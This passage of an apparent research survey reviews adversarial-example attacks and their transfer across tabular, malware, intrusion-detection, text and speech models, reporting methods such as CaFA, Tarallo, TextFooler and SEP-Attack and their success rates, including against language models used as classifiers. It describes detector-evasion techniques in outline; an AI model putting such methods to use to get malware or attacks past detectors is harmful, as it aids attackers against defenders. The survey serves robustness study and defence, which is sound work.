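| CaFA | 78.5%, 67.0% | 54.5%, 28.4% | 72.6%, 32.5% |

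Plain PGD fooled the networks every time but almost never produced a possible record. CaFA, the researchers' own attack, scales each step to the feature's range, rounds integer features to whole numbers and switches categories as units. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the rules while changing as few fields as possible. This produced far more usable records, though the success rate was still well below 100%.

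The comparison exaggerates PGD's failure, because PGD could change values almost without limit, and very large changes are more likely to break rules. CaFA could move a numerical feature by at most a thirtieth of its range. The success rates also include records that the networks misclassified before any attack, which made up 5.3% of the phishing pages, 11.0% of the bank customers and 13.9% of the incomes. But the mined rules rejected 4.6% to 15.3% of genuine test records, so some of the attacks they ruled out may have been feasible.

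Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried the attack on 11 real phishing pages that their detector had caught, editing the pages by hand to match the altered records. With the best versions of the attack, about 55% of the pages evaded the detector and still looked the same to a visitor. The mined rules gave no advantage here over changing as few features as possible, because they missed subtle relations between the proportions of different kinds of link. Eleven pages are too few for a reliable rate, and the researchers had trained the detector themselves, but the experiment shows that some of the altered records correspond to working pages.

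### How strict the rules are

A success rate under constraints depends heavily on which constraints the researchers use. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the rules for the bank data by taking genuine records and breaking one of four relations known to hold. For example, a customer whom the bank did not contact in its previous campaign cannot have a result from that campaign. They then counted how many genuine records each set of rules accepted and how many broken ones it rejected.

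| Set of rules | Genuine records accepted | Broken records caught |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 rules from an older method | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 5,000 rules, used in the main tests | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million rules | 14.4% | 100% |

One version of CaFA succeeded on 88.5% of bank records with the older rules, but on only 28.4% with the 5,000 rules. Most of the difference probably comes from impossible records that the older rules allowed.

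A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Earlier researchers attacked models trained on the phishing data under the older kind of rules, succeeded at most 60% of the time, and concluded that constraints make models harder to attack. CaFA reached 87.6% under rules of that kind. A low success rate may therefore reflect a robust model, strict rules or a weak attack. TabularBench, a benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, removes one source of variation by discarding every adversarial example that breaks the constraints of its data sets, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues.

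### Search finds what gradients miss

The same three researchers combined gradient steps with search in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024). Their attack first runs a version of PGD that respects the constraints, then runs a slower genetic algorithm on the records where PGD failed. The combination lowered model accuracy by up to 96.1% more than the gradient attack alone and by up to 21.7% more than the genetic algorithm alone. It took as little as a fifth of the genetic algorithm's time.

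In one example from an earlier version, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), two gradient attacks found valid adversarial examples for 17.3% and a further 15.1% of the records, and the genetic algorithm added 65.5%. Another passage of the preprint gives the gradient attacks' share as 43.3%, so these figures are only a rough guide. By either count, testing the model with gradient attacks alone would have missed more than half of the records with a valid adversarial example.

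### Transfer from networks to trees

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), Rajhans and Khawarey showed that gradient-based tests of decision trees can be misleading, because a tree's output changes only at thresholds. They attacked XGBoost, a popular method that builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They measured robustness by averaging the model's accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

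On phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy was 0.981 on unaltered records and 0.980 under an attack that estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time. Under a random search that keeps any change that raises the loss, its accuracy was 0.362. On a set of network traffic records, accuracy was 0.886 under the gradient attack and 0.299 under the random search. Most of the gradient attack's small test changes crossed no threshold in the model's trees, so the estimated gradient was close to zero and the attack moved in an effectively random direction. Giving it more queries on the phishing data did not help.

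Rajhans and Khawarey ran each of these attacks on only 300 test records and constrained the changes only by their norm. They say the phishing features have only two or three possible values. A change of less than a third of a standard deviation cannot turn one such value into another, so the altered records were probably impossible. The low scores show that the estimated gradients made the model look more robust than it was, but they don't show that real phishing pages would get past it.

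An attacker can get around the flat output of trees by taking the gradient from a neural network that imitates the trees. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) did this to attack XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained for tables in general. They classify a row using labelled example rows that the user supplies with it, without further training for the task.

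For each victim, the researchers trained a small neural network, the surrogate, to reproduce the victim's probabilities. The surrogate's predictions matched the victim's on about 98% to 99% of unaltered rows. Using only rows that the victim had classified correctly, they ran 50 steps of PGD with momentum on the surrogate and tested the altered rows on the victim. As a control, they added random noise with the same max-norm limit.

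The rows came from two collections of network traffic. CIC-IDS2017 contains harmless and malicious traffic, and N-BaIoT contains traffic from internet-connected devices, some of it produced by botnets. The table shows how many percentage points more often the attack changed the victim model's classification than the noise did. The budget is given in brackets, in standard deviations.

| Victim | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
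|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 (0.20) | 54.3 (0.30) |
| TabICL | 35.1 (0.05) | 51.4 (0.50) |
| XGBoost | 38.5 (0.30) | 52.0 (0.10) |

Perturbations computed on a smooth network therefore transferred to trees, which have no useful gradient of their own, and did much better than chance. The noise control matters because the raw rates can be misleading. With a budget of 0.50 on CIC-IDS2017, noise fooled TabICL only 0.6 percentage points less often than the attack did. On N-BaIoT with the same budget, the attack changed XGBoost's answer on 64.7% of rows, and noise changed it on 26.1%.

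The attacker in these tests had to query the victim for its probabilities to train the surrogate, so the results don't apply to an attacker who has had no contact with the victim.

### Traffic statistics that depend on one another

Nassiri and colleagues warn that their perturbations may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send. They let every input change freely and enforced no relations between inputs, although many of an intrusion detector's inputs are statistics of the same packets.

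Suppose one side of a connection sends four packets of 100, 100, 100 and 500 bytes. The total is 800 bytes, the mean is 200, the maximum is 500, the variance is 30,000 and the standard deviation is about 173. If an attacker raises the mean to 250 by padding one of the small packets to 300 bytes, the total rises to 1,000, the variance falls to 27,500 and the standard deviation falls to about 166. Other ways of raising the mean would affect the variance differently, but none could leave the total unchanged without changing the number of packets.

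The CIC-IDS2017 dataset records both the standard deviation and the variance of packet length. The variance is always the square of the standard deviation, so an attack that raises one and lowers the other produces a record that no real traffic could have. Nassiri and colleagues removed both inputs before testing, along with five others, because each of the seven could separate most harmless from malicious traffic by itself. That left 75 inputs for CIC-IDS2017 and 114 for N-BaIoT, and the attack could change each independently.

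Their rates therefore measure weaknesses in the models' input space. Requiring valid traffic under the same budgets would probably lower the rates, but by how much is hard to predict. The fall from 100% to 28.4% on the bank data shows that the reduction can be large, but that comparison changed both the rules and the attack, and its records had only 11 fields. Traffic records have many more fields for an attacker to change, but also many more relations that restrict those changes.

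*Constrained Adaptive Attack* runs a gradient attack first, then a genetic algorithm on the remaining records. On most data sets this order saved a lot of time because the gradient attack dealt with the easy records. On CTU, a set of botnet traffic, the combined attack was slightly slower than the genetic algorithm alone, so the gradient steps probably found few valid examples there. This fits the earlier difficulty with traffic data, in which the penalties for different relations pulled the attack in conflicting directions. Even where the gradient steps failed, the model may still have been vulnerable, because the genetic algorithm still ran on the remaining records.

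Some researchers avoid the problem by altering packets instead of statistics. Nassiri and colleagues cite PLAA, an attack that builds adversarial traffic packet by packet to keep the flow valid and its malicious purpose intact. The detector's own software then calculates the statistics from those packets, so the relations between the statistics hold.

### Android detectors and rounded perturbations

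*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) argues that earlier tests of Android malware detectors were too easy because of how they rounded feature values. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), but gradient attacks usually produce fractions, which the tester must then round. If an attack raises several features from 0 to 0.3, ordinary rounding returns them all to 0 and erases the perturbation.

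The researchers introduced a way of rounding that prioritizes some changes over others. This rounding method alone raised the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack on an undefended network from 49.45%, with the better of two older methods, to 100%. They also designed a new attack for binary features and tested it on eight detectors. The most resistant was PAD-SMA, which had kept more than 83.45% accuracy against 15 earlier gradient attacks with no limit on the size of the change. The new attack got 36.34% of malicious apps past PAD-SMA by altering fewer than 10 features, 89.79% by altering up to 50, and 94.56% with no limit.

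These were white-box attacks on feature vectors, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not build the altered apps. Pierazzi and colleagues found that inserting real code has side effects, which could make some of the changes impossible or less effective. The results still count against the defences, because their reported robustness was also measured with attacks on vectors. Much of PAD-SMA's apparent strength came from testing it with attacks that worked poorly on binary features.

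### Windows malware that has to run again

Digregorio and colleagues went further and modified working malware. The detector observes the sequence of requests that a program makes to the operating system as it runs, and their attack, Tarallo, adds requests to that sequence. They first tested altered sequences from 2,708 malware samples that the detector had caught, without changing the programs themselves. The table compares three ways of choosing the added requests when the sequence may grow by at most 20% or 70%.

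| Method | Up to 20% longer | Up to 70% longer |
|---|---|---|
| Tarallo | 97.4% | 98.6% |
| Earlier gradient-based method | 64.9% | 92.6% |
| Random additions | 26.7% | 70.2% |

Tarallo evaded the detector with an average of 27 additions, while the earlier method needed 202. The gradient was therefore most useful when the attacker had to keep the changes small. When larger changes were allowed, random additions also worked most of the time.

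The researchers then modified the programs, ran each one five more times, and counted the runs that the detector classified as harmless. The table gives these as a share of all runs, with the total number of runs in brackets, for additions computed from the longest recorded sequence and for additions computed from several sequences together.

| Limit on additions and choice of requests | Longest sequence | Several sequences |
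|---|---|---|
| 5%, very few kinds of request | 98.6% (73) | 88.9% (90) |
| 5%, any number of kinds | 59.9% (416) | 87.0% (723) |
| 120%, any number of kinds | 57.0% (1,414) | 64.8% (1,571) |

The paper's headline figure of up to 99% is the table's first entry, which comes from only 73 runs. Under the broadest conditions, the rates were 57.0% and 64.8%. The number of runs rises with the limit, so the table seems to leave out programs for which the attack found no solution within the limit, and even these lower rates may be too high. Digregorio and colleagues explain the lower rates partly by variation between runs, since a longer list of additions gives more chances for something to end up in the wrong place.

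To check whether the modified malware still worked, the researchers also compared its requests with those the original program made in every run. The original behaviour remained in 89% of cases. They treat this as a lower bound because some of the other 11% may have differed only through ordinary variation. They report this figure separately from the evasion rates, so the share of programs that both evaded the detector and kept working could be lower than either figure.

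For the transfer test, the researchers computed the additions on one detector and ran the modified malware against another that encodes the requests differently. They conclude that the attack remains effective without knowledge of the target detector. But at its recommended threshold, which produces false alarms for 0.1% of harmless programs, the target could not reliably recognise even the original malware. The researchers had to choose thresholds that caught more malware instead of keeping to that rate. This makes it hard to tell how well the attack would transfer to a detector that works as intended.

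### The price of a detector that additions cannot fool

Tarallo can only add requests, because removing them would break the malware. Defenders can exploit this kind of restriction with a monotone detector, whose score never falls when a feature rises. If the attacker can only raise features, no edit can bring a malicious file below the alarm threshold, whether the attacker chooses the edit at random, with the detector's own gradient or with a surrogate model's.

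Gimenez and colleagues measured how much this guarantee worsens detection. They trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs, using either 40 features picked by hand to be hard for an attacker to lower or EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. They measured robustness by running eight attacks on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught, then counting the files for which every attack failed. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one (50% for guessing).

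| Features | Model | AUC | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hand-picked | Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 hand-picked | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On the hand-picked features, making the trees monotone lowered the AUC by 16.1 percentage points and kept two more files out of 200 from evading detection. Making the neural network monotone lowered its AUC even more, from 89.9% to 69.0%, although the ordinary network had already resisted every attack. Most of the measured robustness therefore came from the choice of features. The monotone models' guarantee also covers additions that nobody has thought of yet, but few operators could accept a detector that ranks a harmless file above a malicious one almost a quarter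 of the time. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest, which has no guarantee but detected malware best among the models on these features.

On EMBER, the monotone trees were slightly easier to attack than the ordinary ones. Many EMBER features are proportions, which an attacker can lower by adding other content, so a score that rises with every feature offers no protection. Gimenez and colleagues tried to fix this with ERDALT, a system that uses 1,033 known adversarial examples to learn combinations of features that those attacks do not lower, then applies a monotone network to them. It reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted attack on 96.0% of files.

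A simpler method did better in the same tests. It discarded every feature that any of the known attacks had lowered and trained a random forest on the rest. The forest had an AUC of 95.2% and resisted every attack. The known examples probably came from the same eight attacks as the test, and if so, the result is weak evidence of how the method would handle new kinds of edit.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one, given suitable features. In principle, then, a monotone detector need not be less accurate than other robust detectors. But the proof derives those features from a robust detector that already exists, so it doesn't show how to find them when designing a new one.

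### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers don't compute gradients, contrary to the premise of much of this research. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with both industry and academia and could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to make a real-world adversarial example. The phishing pages that got past a commercial detector after simple cropping, masking or blurring are consistent with their argument.

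*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to intrusion detection. Outsiders do not have the detector's gradients, the systems are not designed to answer their queries, and the features are strongly correlated and constrained. The paper concludes that blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, are more practical than gradient attacks, and that most defences against gradient attacks have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits in this field. Limited access does hinder white-box and query-based attacks. It does not rule out transfer attacks, which use a surrogate model's gradients and do not need to query the detector, although the constraints on traffic make these harder too.

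Published lists of real incidents offer little evidence against Apruzzese and colleagues. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goals.

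The absence of known cases is limited evidence, because a modified program or web page doesn't show how its author chose the changes, and a criminal who used a surrogate's gradients would have no reason to say so. Still, it is plausible that attackers rarely use gradients, since easier methods often work. Even in Tarallo's tests, random additions evaded the detector 70.2% of the time when the attacker could make the sequence much longer.

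A defender who wants to know whether adversarial examples exist may have reason to compute gradients even if attackers do not, since an attacker may find the same examples by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. The researchers expect this attack to work much like their own, which uses the gradient to identify promising changes and then tests a number of them. Testing more candidates per step improved the gradient-based attack only a little, which they attribute to the gradient having already picked out the important points.

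Gradient-based tests have also exposed weaknesses that other tests missed. PAD-SMA looked strong until Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked it with a method suited to its features. The attack by Nassiri and colleagues beat random noise by 35 to 54 percentage points in the best comparisons, so testing with noise alone would have made those models look much safer. Gradients also take little compute, so the constrained adaptive attack uses them before its slower search.

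Gradient-based tests are less convincing when their results stay in feature space. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, accepts gradient attacks on hand-made features only if the resulting changes can be made in a real file. PGD had a 100% success rate on the bank data, but almost none of the altered records were possible. A gradient test can also miss weaknesses, as it did for XGBoost and for most records in the example from the constrained adaptive attack. A defender who relies on such a test therefore needs to check that the altered inputs are possible and then run a search that does not depend on gradients.

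## Text and speech

Comparing text with speech helps separate two obstacles to transfer, discrete input and sequence output. A text classifier returns a single label, as an image classifier does, but its input consists of discrete units. Speech recognisers take recordings, which are almost as continuous as photographs, and return a whole sequence of words. If discrete input is the main reason for weak transfer outside images, attacks on speech should transfer better than attacks on text.

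### Why a gradient step lands between words

A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. It then looks up a vector for each token in a table and computes everything else from these vectors. An attacker with the model's parameters can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the vectors. But the attacker can only submit text, and a small step away from a token's vector usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token.

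Suppose each word's vector has two entries, with "film" at (0.40, 0.10), "movie" at (0.50, 0.30) and "flick" at (0.10, 0.60), and the gradient at "film" is (−1, 2). Moving each entry by 0.05 in the direction of the gradient's sign gives (0.35, 0.15). No word has that vector, and the nearest word is still "film", so rounding to the nearest word undoes the attack. Real vectors often have hundreds of entries, which leaves far more empty space between words.

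An attacker can still use the gradient g to choose which words to try. Replacing the vector v for "film" with another word's vector v′ changes the loss by about g·(v′ − v), which is 0.3 for "movie" and 1.3 for "flick". HotFlip, an attack described in *Evasion Attacks* (2026), uses gradients to choose character and word swaps. The estimate is rough when the two vectors are far apart, and "flick" is 0.58 away from "film", so the attacker has to test the most promising swaps.

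Other attacks search without using gradients. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's confidence falls. It then tries synonyms for the most important words until the label changes. GeneticAttack uses a genetic algorithm to search for combinations of swaps. Both accept a synonym only if its vector is close enough to the original word's, and TextFooler also compares vectors for the whole text.

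### A swap that keeps the label and one that changes it

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes examples from a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier labels "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but changing "film" to "films" switches the label to positive. The altered sentence still means that people should skip the film, so the positive label is wrong.

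Another review says the filmmakers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. This counts as a classifier error when measuring the attack's success rate, but a reader would probably agree that the new sentence is negative. The classifier's answer is correct because the attack changed the review's meaning.

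The number of changed words doesn't reliably show whether an edit preserves a text's meaning. Morris and colleagues change "summer's day" to "winter's day" in a line by Shakespeare, which alters one word and reverses the comparison. On images, a norm bound can keep most labels correct without anyone checking each picture, but no comparable bound is available for text.

### Enforcing the checks

Morris and colleagues tested how often published attacks preserve meaning by running TextFooler on BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, and GeneticAttack on an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads words in order. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Both averages fell below that minimum, but they don't show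 what share of the individual texts did.

A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People shown a mix of unaltered sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler correctly identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's checks. They used human ratings to set higher minimum cosine similarities, 0.9 between a word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and altered texts, and they rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT. IMDB, Yelp and MR contain reviews, while SNLI and MNLI test entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another.

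| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, original checks | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success, stricter checks | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning rating, original checks | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, stricter checks | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |

The attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word check had the largest effect. When Morris and colleagues removed it, the success rate on Yelp rose from 5.3% to 74.6%, compared with 22.9% when they removed only the check on whole texts and 5.8% when they removed only the grammar check.

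A better search wouldn't have recovered much of the loss. On MR, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% of texts under the strict checks, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's, and it used over 160 times as many queries. But the checks may reject some valid swaps. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that people could write a substantial number of adversarial examples by swapping words without changing the meaning. The strict success rates may therefore understate real errors, although the original rates overstate them.

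Automatic checks can also accept bad swaps. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four widely used methods produce many substitutes that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One cause is that synonym lists ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses, which would explain how a "ride" became a "motorbike". The paper also found that requiring similar vectors does not reliably exclude such swaps.

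As with images, how much this matters depends on the attacker. A spammer, for example, can tolerate bad grammar as long as readers understand the message.

### Transfer between text classifiers

An attacker who changes a word can submit the same altered text to any classifier, but different tokenizers may turn it into very different inputs. If "terrible" becomes "terrlble", a model that reads whole words may treat it as an unknown word, one that reads parts of words may split it into several unfamiliar pieces, and one that reads characters receives a single changed letter. An edit that works because one tokenizer breaks up the word may have no effect on a model that uses a different tokenizer.

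*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) measured how differences between the surrogate and victim models affect transfer. As a baseline, the researchers measured the transfer rate between two copies of a model that had started from different random weights. They then compared this with the rate for surrogates that differed from the victim in one respect. The tokenizer had the largest effect, followed by the architecture, the type of word vector and the size of the model. This order held for every attack and data set they tried.

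Early results with pretrained models were mixed. *Is BERT Really Robust?* found moderate transfer, with more for entailment than for text classification. It also found that examples made on BERT transferred better than those made on less accurate models. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) also found more transfer for entailment, but *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) found more for text classification. Its examples lowered BERT's accuracy to 0% on both Yelp and MNLI, while an LSTM still classified 52.5% of the Yelp examples correctly and an entailment network called ESIM classified 65.1% of the MNLI examples correctly. These figures don't settle which task has more transfer, because the LSTM and ESIM are different models and would have made some errors without an attack.

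More recent attacks transfer much better. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines four surrogate models using several sets of weights. For each set, it replaces more words than the budget allows, then restores the original words that matter least. It repeats this several times and prefers candidates that still fool the surrogates when a few of their words change again. This last step resembles random resizing in image attacks.

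The table compares SEP-Attack with two earlier transfer attacks that also use several surrogates. Each cell gives the success rates against BERT, an LSTM and the convolutional network TextCNN, in that order. The surrogates never included the victim's own architecture. AG is a collection of news items sorted by topic.

| Data set | TextFooler on an ensemble | HAWR | SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short) | 19.1%, 26.2%, 22.2% | 38.0%, 49.5%, 45.6% | 70.2%, 78.5%, 75.9% |
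| AG (short) | 12.7%, 6.4%, 16.3% | 22.4%, 23.5%, 22.2% | 58.8%, 63.2%, 63.7% |
| Yelp (long) | 27.5%, 30.0%, 27.0% | 42.7%, 52.8%, 52.7% | 93.0%, 93.6%, 82.9% |
| IMDB (long) | 37.4%, 46.5%, 53.0% | 25.9%, 65.7%, 57.7% | 99.1%, 99.5%, 98.8% |

BERT, the only pretrained model attacked in the table, was a little harder to fool on short texts, but pretraining gave it almost no protection from SEP-Attack on long ones. A long review gives the attacker more words to change. The attack's budget was 0.15, apparently the maximum share of words it could replace, which would allow 30 changes in a 200-word review.

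The attacker could submit ten candidates per text and needed only one to work, so these rates are not directly comparable with most transfer rates for images. If each candidate had an independent 10% chance, at least one of ten would work 65% of the time. Both earlier attacks also had ten attempts, so the number of attempts does not explain SEP-Attack's advantage over them. Most of that advantage probably comes from the repeated search, since the attack's more elaborate parts contribute little. Against BERT on AG, choosing the surrogates' weights at random lowered the success rate from 58.8% to 57.3%, and skipping the final selection lowered it to 58.4%.

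SEP-Attack also fooled sentiment classifiers from Alibaba and Google on 64.1% and 75.3% of 100 Yelp reviews, while neither earlier transfer attack exceeded 18.6%. It succeeded on 32% to 42% of AG texts and 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews against three language models used as classifiers (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5). All three models were old by 2026, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

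*SEP-Attack* limits how much a successful attack can change the text, but does not require a reader to confirm that the original label still fits. The study by Morris and colleagues suggests that some of the counted errors may be correct answers to reviews whose meaning has changed. If so, they also inflate the transfer rate, because every good classifier should change its answer when the meaning changes.

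### Changing a recording

A digital recording is a list of numbers that give the height of the sound wave at successive moments. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked recordings with 16,000 numbers per second, each with 65,536 possible values, compared with 256 for a colour value in an ordinary image. Digital sound is therefore at least as close to continuous as a digital image, and an attacker can make a small change at any point.

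The attack targeted DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser. It divides a recording into 50 frames per second and summarises the frequencies in each. A recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then assigns each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. To produce a transcript, the program merges repeated symbols and removes the blanks.

Many sequences of symbols give the same transcript. With three frames, and a dash for the blank, "ab" can come from aab, abb, ab-, a-b or -ab. Suppose every frame gives "a" a probability of 0.5, "b" 0.4 and the blank 0.1. The five sequences have probabilities of 0.10, 0.08, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, which add up to 0.24. The negative logarithm of this sum, 1.43, is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss for "ab". The loss falls smoothly as the transcript becomes more probable, so an attacker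 can compute its gradient with respect to the recording by working backward through the network and the frequency analysis.

Carlini and Wagner minimised

‖r‖₂² + c × (CTC loss for the chosen phrase)

subject to a limit on the loudness of r. Each time they found a solution, they lowered the limit and continued. They took 100 recordings and tried to turn each into ten different wrong phrases, counting a success only if the transcript matched the phrase exactly. They succeeded every time. The average perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which means that its peak was about 2.8% as high. This is close to the 3.1% that a budget of 8/255 allows on an image.

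Earlier attacks on speech recognition used perturbations described as nearly inaudible, but Qin, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) that people could easily hear them. Their own attack produced the chosen sentence every time while hiding the changes under louder sounds at similar frequencies. A test with listeners supported their claim that the changes were effectively imperceptible.

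Carlini and Wagner's attacks on speech recognition were white-box, and some of their properties suggested they might not transfer to other models. A single step along the sign of the gradient could cause an error but not produce a chosen phrase, because the loss fell at first and then levelled off. Slight random noise also stopped the model from producing the chosen transcript, unless the attacker had designed the perturbation to withstand noise, which made it louder. Carlini and Wagner left transfer as an open question.

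### Why chosen phrases rarely transferred

Later tests found that audio altered to make one speech recogniser output a chosen phrase almost never worked on another, even when both had been trained with the same architecture, data and settings. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. They began with DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a much simpler recogniser.

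The simple recogniser had about 250,000 parameters and transcribed one-second recordings of the numbers one to nine. It summarised the frequencies in each frame with a fixed calculation called MFCC, then used a recurrent network to assign a letter to each frame. Abdullah and colleagues trained five copies with identical settings. For each copy, they altered recordings of every number so that the copy would transcribe them as each of the other numbers, without limiting the size of the change. They counted a transfer only if another copy also output the intended number.

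They then repeated the experiment with one change to the original design each time.

| Change to the simple recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits, flattened into a line, instead of sound | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCC | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a sequence of letters | 99% |
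| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four numbers in a row instead of one | 4% |

The form of the output affected transfer the most. With the same recordings, almost every example transferred when the recogniser returned one label instead of a sequence. For a sequence, the second recogniser has to output suitable letters in many frames, and a few wrong letters can make the word wrong.

If each word had a 42% chance of transferring independently, all four numbers would transfer about 3% of the time (0.42⁴), close to the measured 4%. At the same rate, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. This is only a rough guide, because words in a sentence are not independent. But it shows how an exact match becomes unlikely even when single words often transfer.

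The recurrent network and MFCC also reduced transfer. Abdullah and colleagues think MFCC smooths out details that a perturbation could exploit. The number of attack steps hardly mattered with MFCC, but without it, transfer fell from 65% after 50 steps to 57% after 500, which suggests that the extra steps had fitted the perturbation to one copy of the model.

The 19% result for images is the hardest to interpret, because the researchers flattened each image, which separates neighbouring pixels, and then processed it with a calculation designed for sound. When they attacked ordinary convolutional networks trained on MNIST, every targeted example transferred. The 19% therefore doesn't show that adversarial images transfer worse than adversarial audio in general.

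The simple recognisers were also nearly identical, so an attacker should not expect 99% against an unfamiliar model. *AS2T* (2022) tested transfer between 14 systems that identify the speaker, a task with one label per recording. Untargeted examples made on one system, Ivector, lowered the accuracy of the other 13 by 0.5 to 33.8 percentage points. Differences between models therefore remain an obstacle to transfer even when returning a single label removes another.

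Abdullah and colleagues could not confirm their explanation on full-sized recognisers. They trained several on 1,000 hours of speech using the wav2letter architecture, which has no recurrent network, and none of the examples transferred. They attributed this to the size of the models and the number and length of possible sentences, which is plausible given the smaller experiments. They predicted that real recognisers would remain resistant to targeted transfer because accurate transcription requires a large vocabulary and long sequences.

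### Transfer after pretraining

Some evidence already suggested that targeted transfer was possible. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) describes CommanderSong, an attack that added random noise while computing the perturbation. Its examples transferred from a recogniser built with the Kaldi toolkit to one from the company iFlytek. The paper argues that earlier examples may have failed because they fitted DeepSpeech too closely, and that robustness to noise may matter more than similarity between models.

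Many recent speech recognisers first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts, which is called self-supervised learning, and only then learn to transcribe. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* and *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) both report that targeted examples transfer between such recognisers, which weakens the prediction further. These models still produce sequences from large vocabularies, so those features make transfer harder but don't rule it out. Transfer may occur because self-supervised learning leads different models to represent sound in similar ways.

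Some recent work has a less demanding goal. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters a numerical representation of the speech, turns the result back into sound, and counts the attack as successful if the transcript contains many errors of any kind. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words.

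Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested this kind of attack for the case where an organisation downloads a public speech recogniser, trains it further on its own data and keeps the result private, so the attacker has only the public version. They took four public models, including two sizes of Whisper, and adapted each to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They computed perturbations on the public versions and limited the change at any point to about 4.5% of the recording's root-mean-square level.

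The attack raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% without querying them. The same examples caused an average rate of about 136% on the public models, so further training left most of the effect in place. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the private models' rate under attack to 42.8%. The researchers' method, which trains partly on perturbations computed against the public model, reduced it to 27.8% and had an error rate of 18.9% on unaltered speech.

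This protection depends partly on the attacker not using the same method. When an attacker applied it to a public model to make a better surrogate, the defended models had error rates of 37.2% to 48.9% in Polish and Portuguese.

These results are consistent with the 0% that Abdullah and colleagues found on full-sized systems. In *TransferBreaker*, the surrogate was the model the victim had been trained from, and the attacker accepted any errors in the transcript. The attack could make a transcript useless, but the experiments did not test whether it could insert a chosen command or fool an unrelated recogniser.

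### Does discreteness explain weak transfer?

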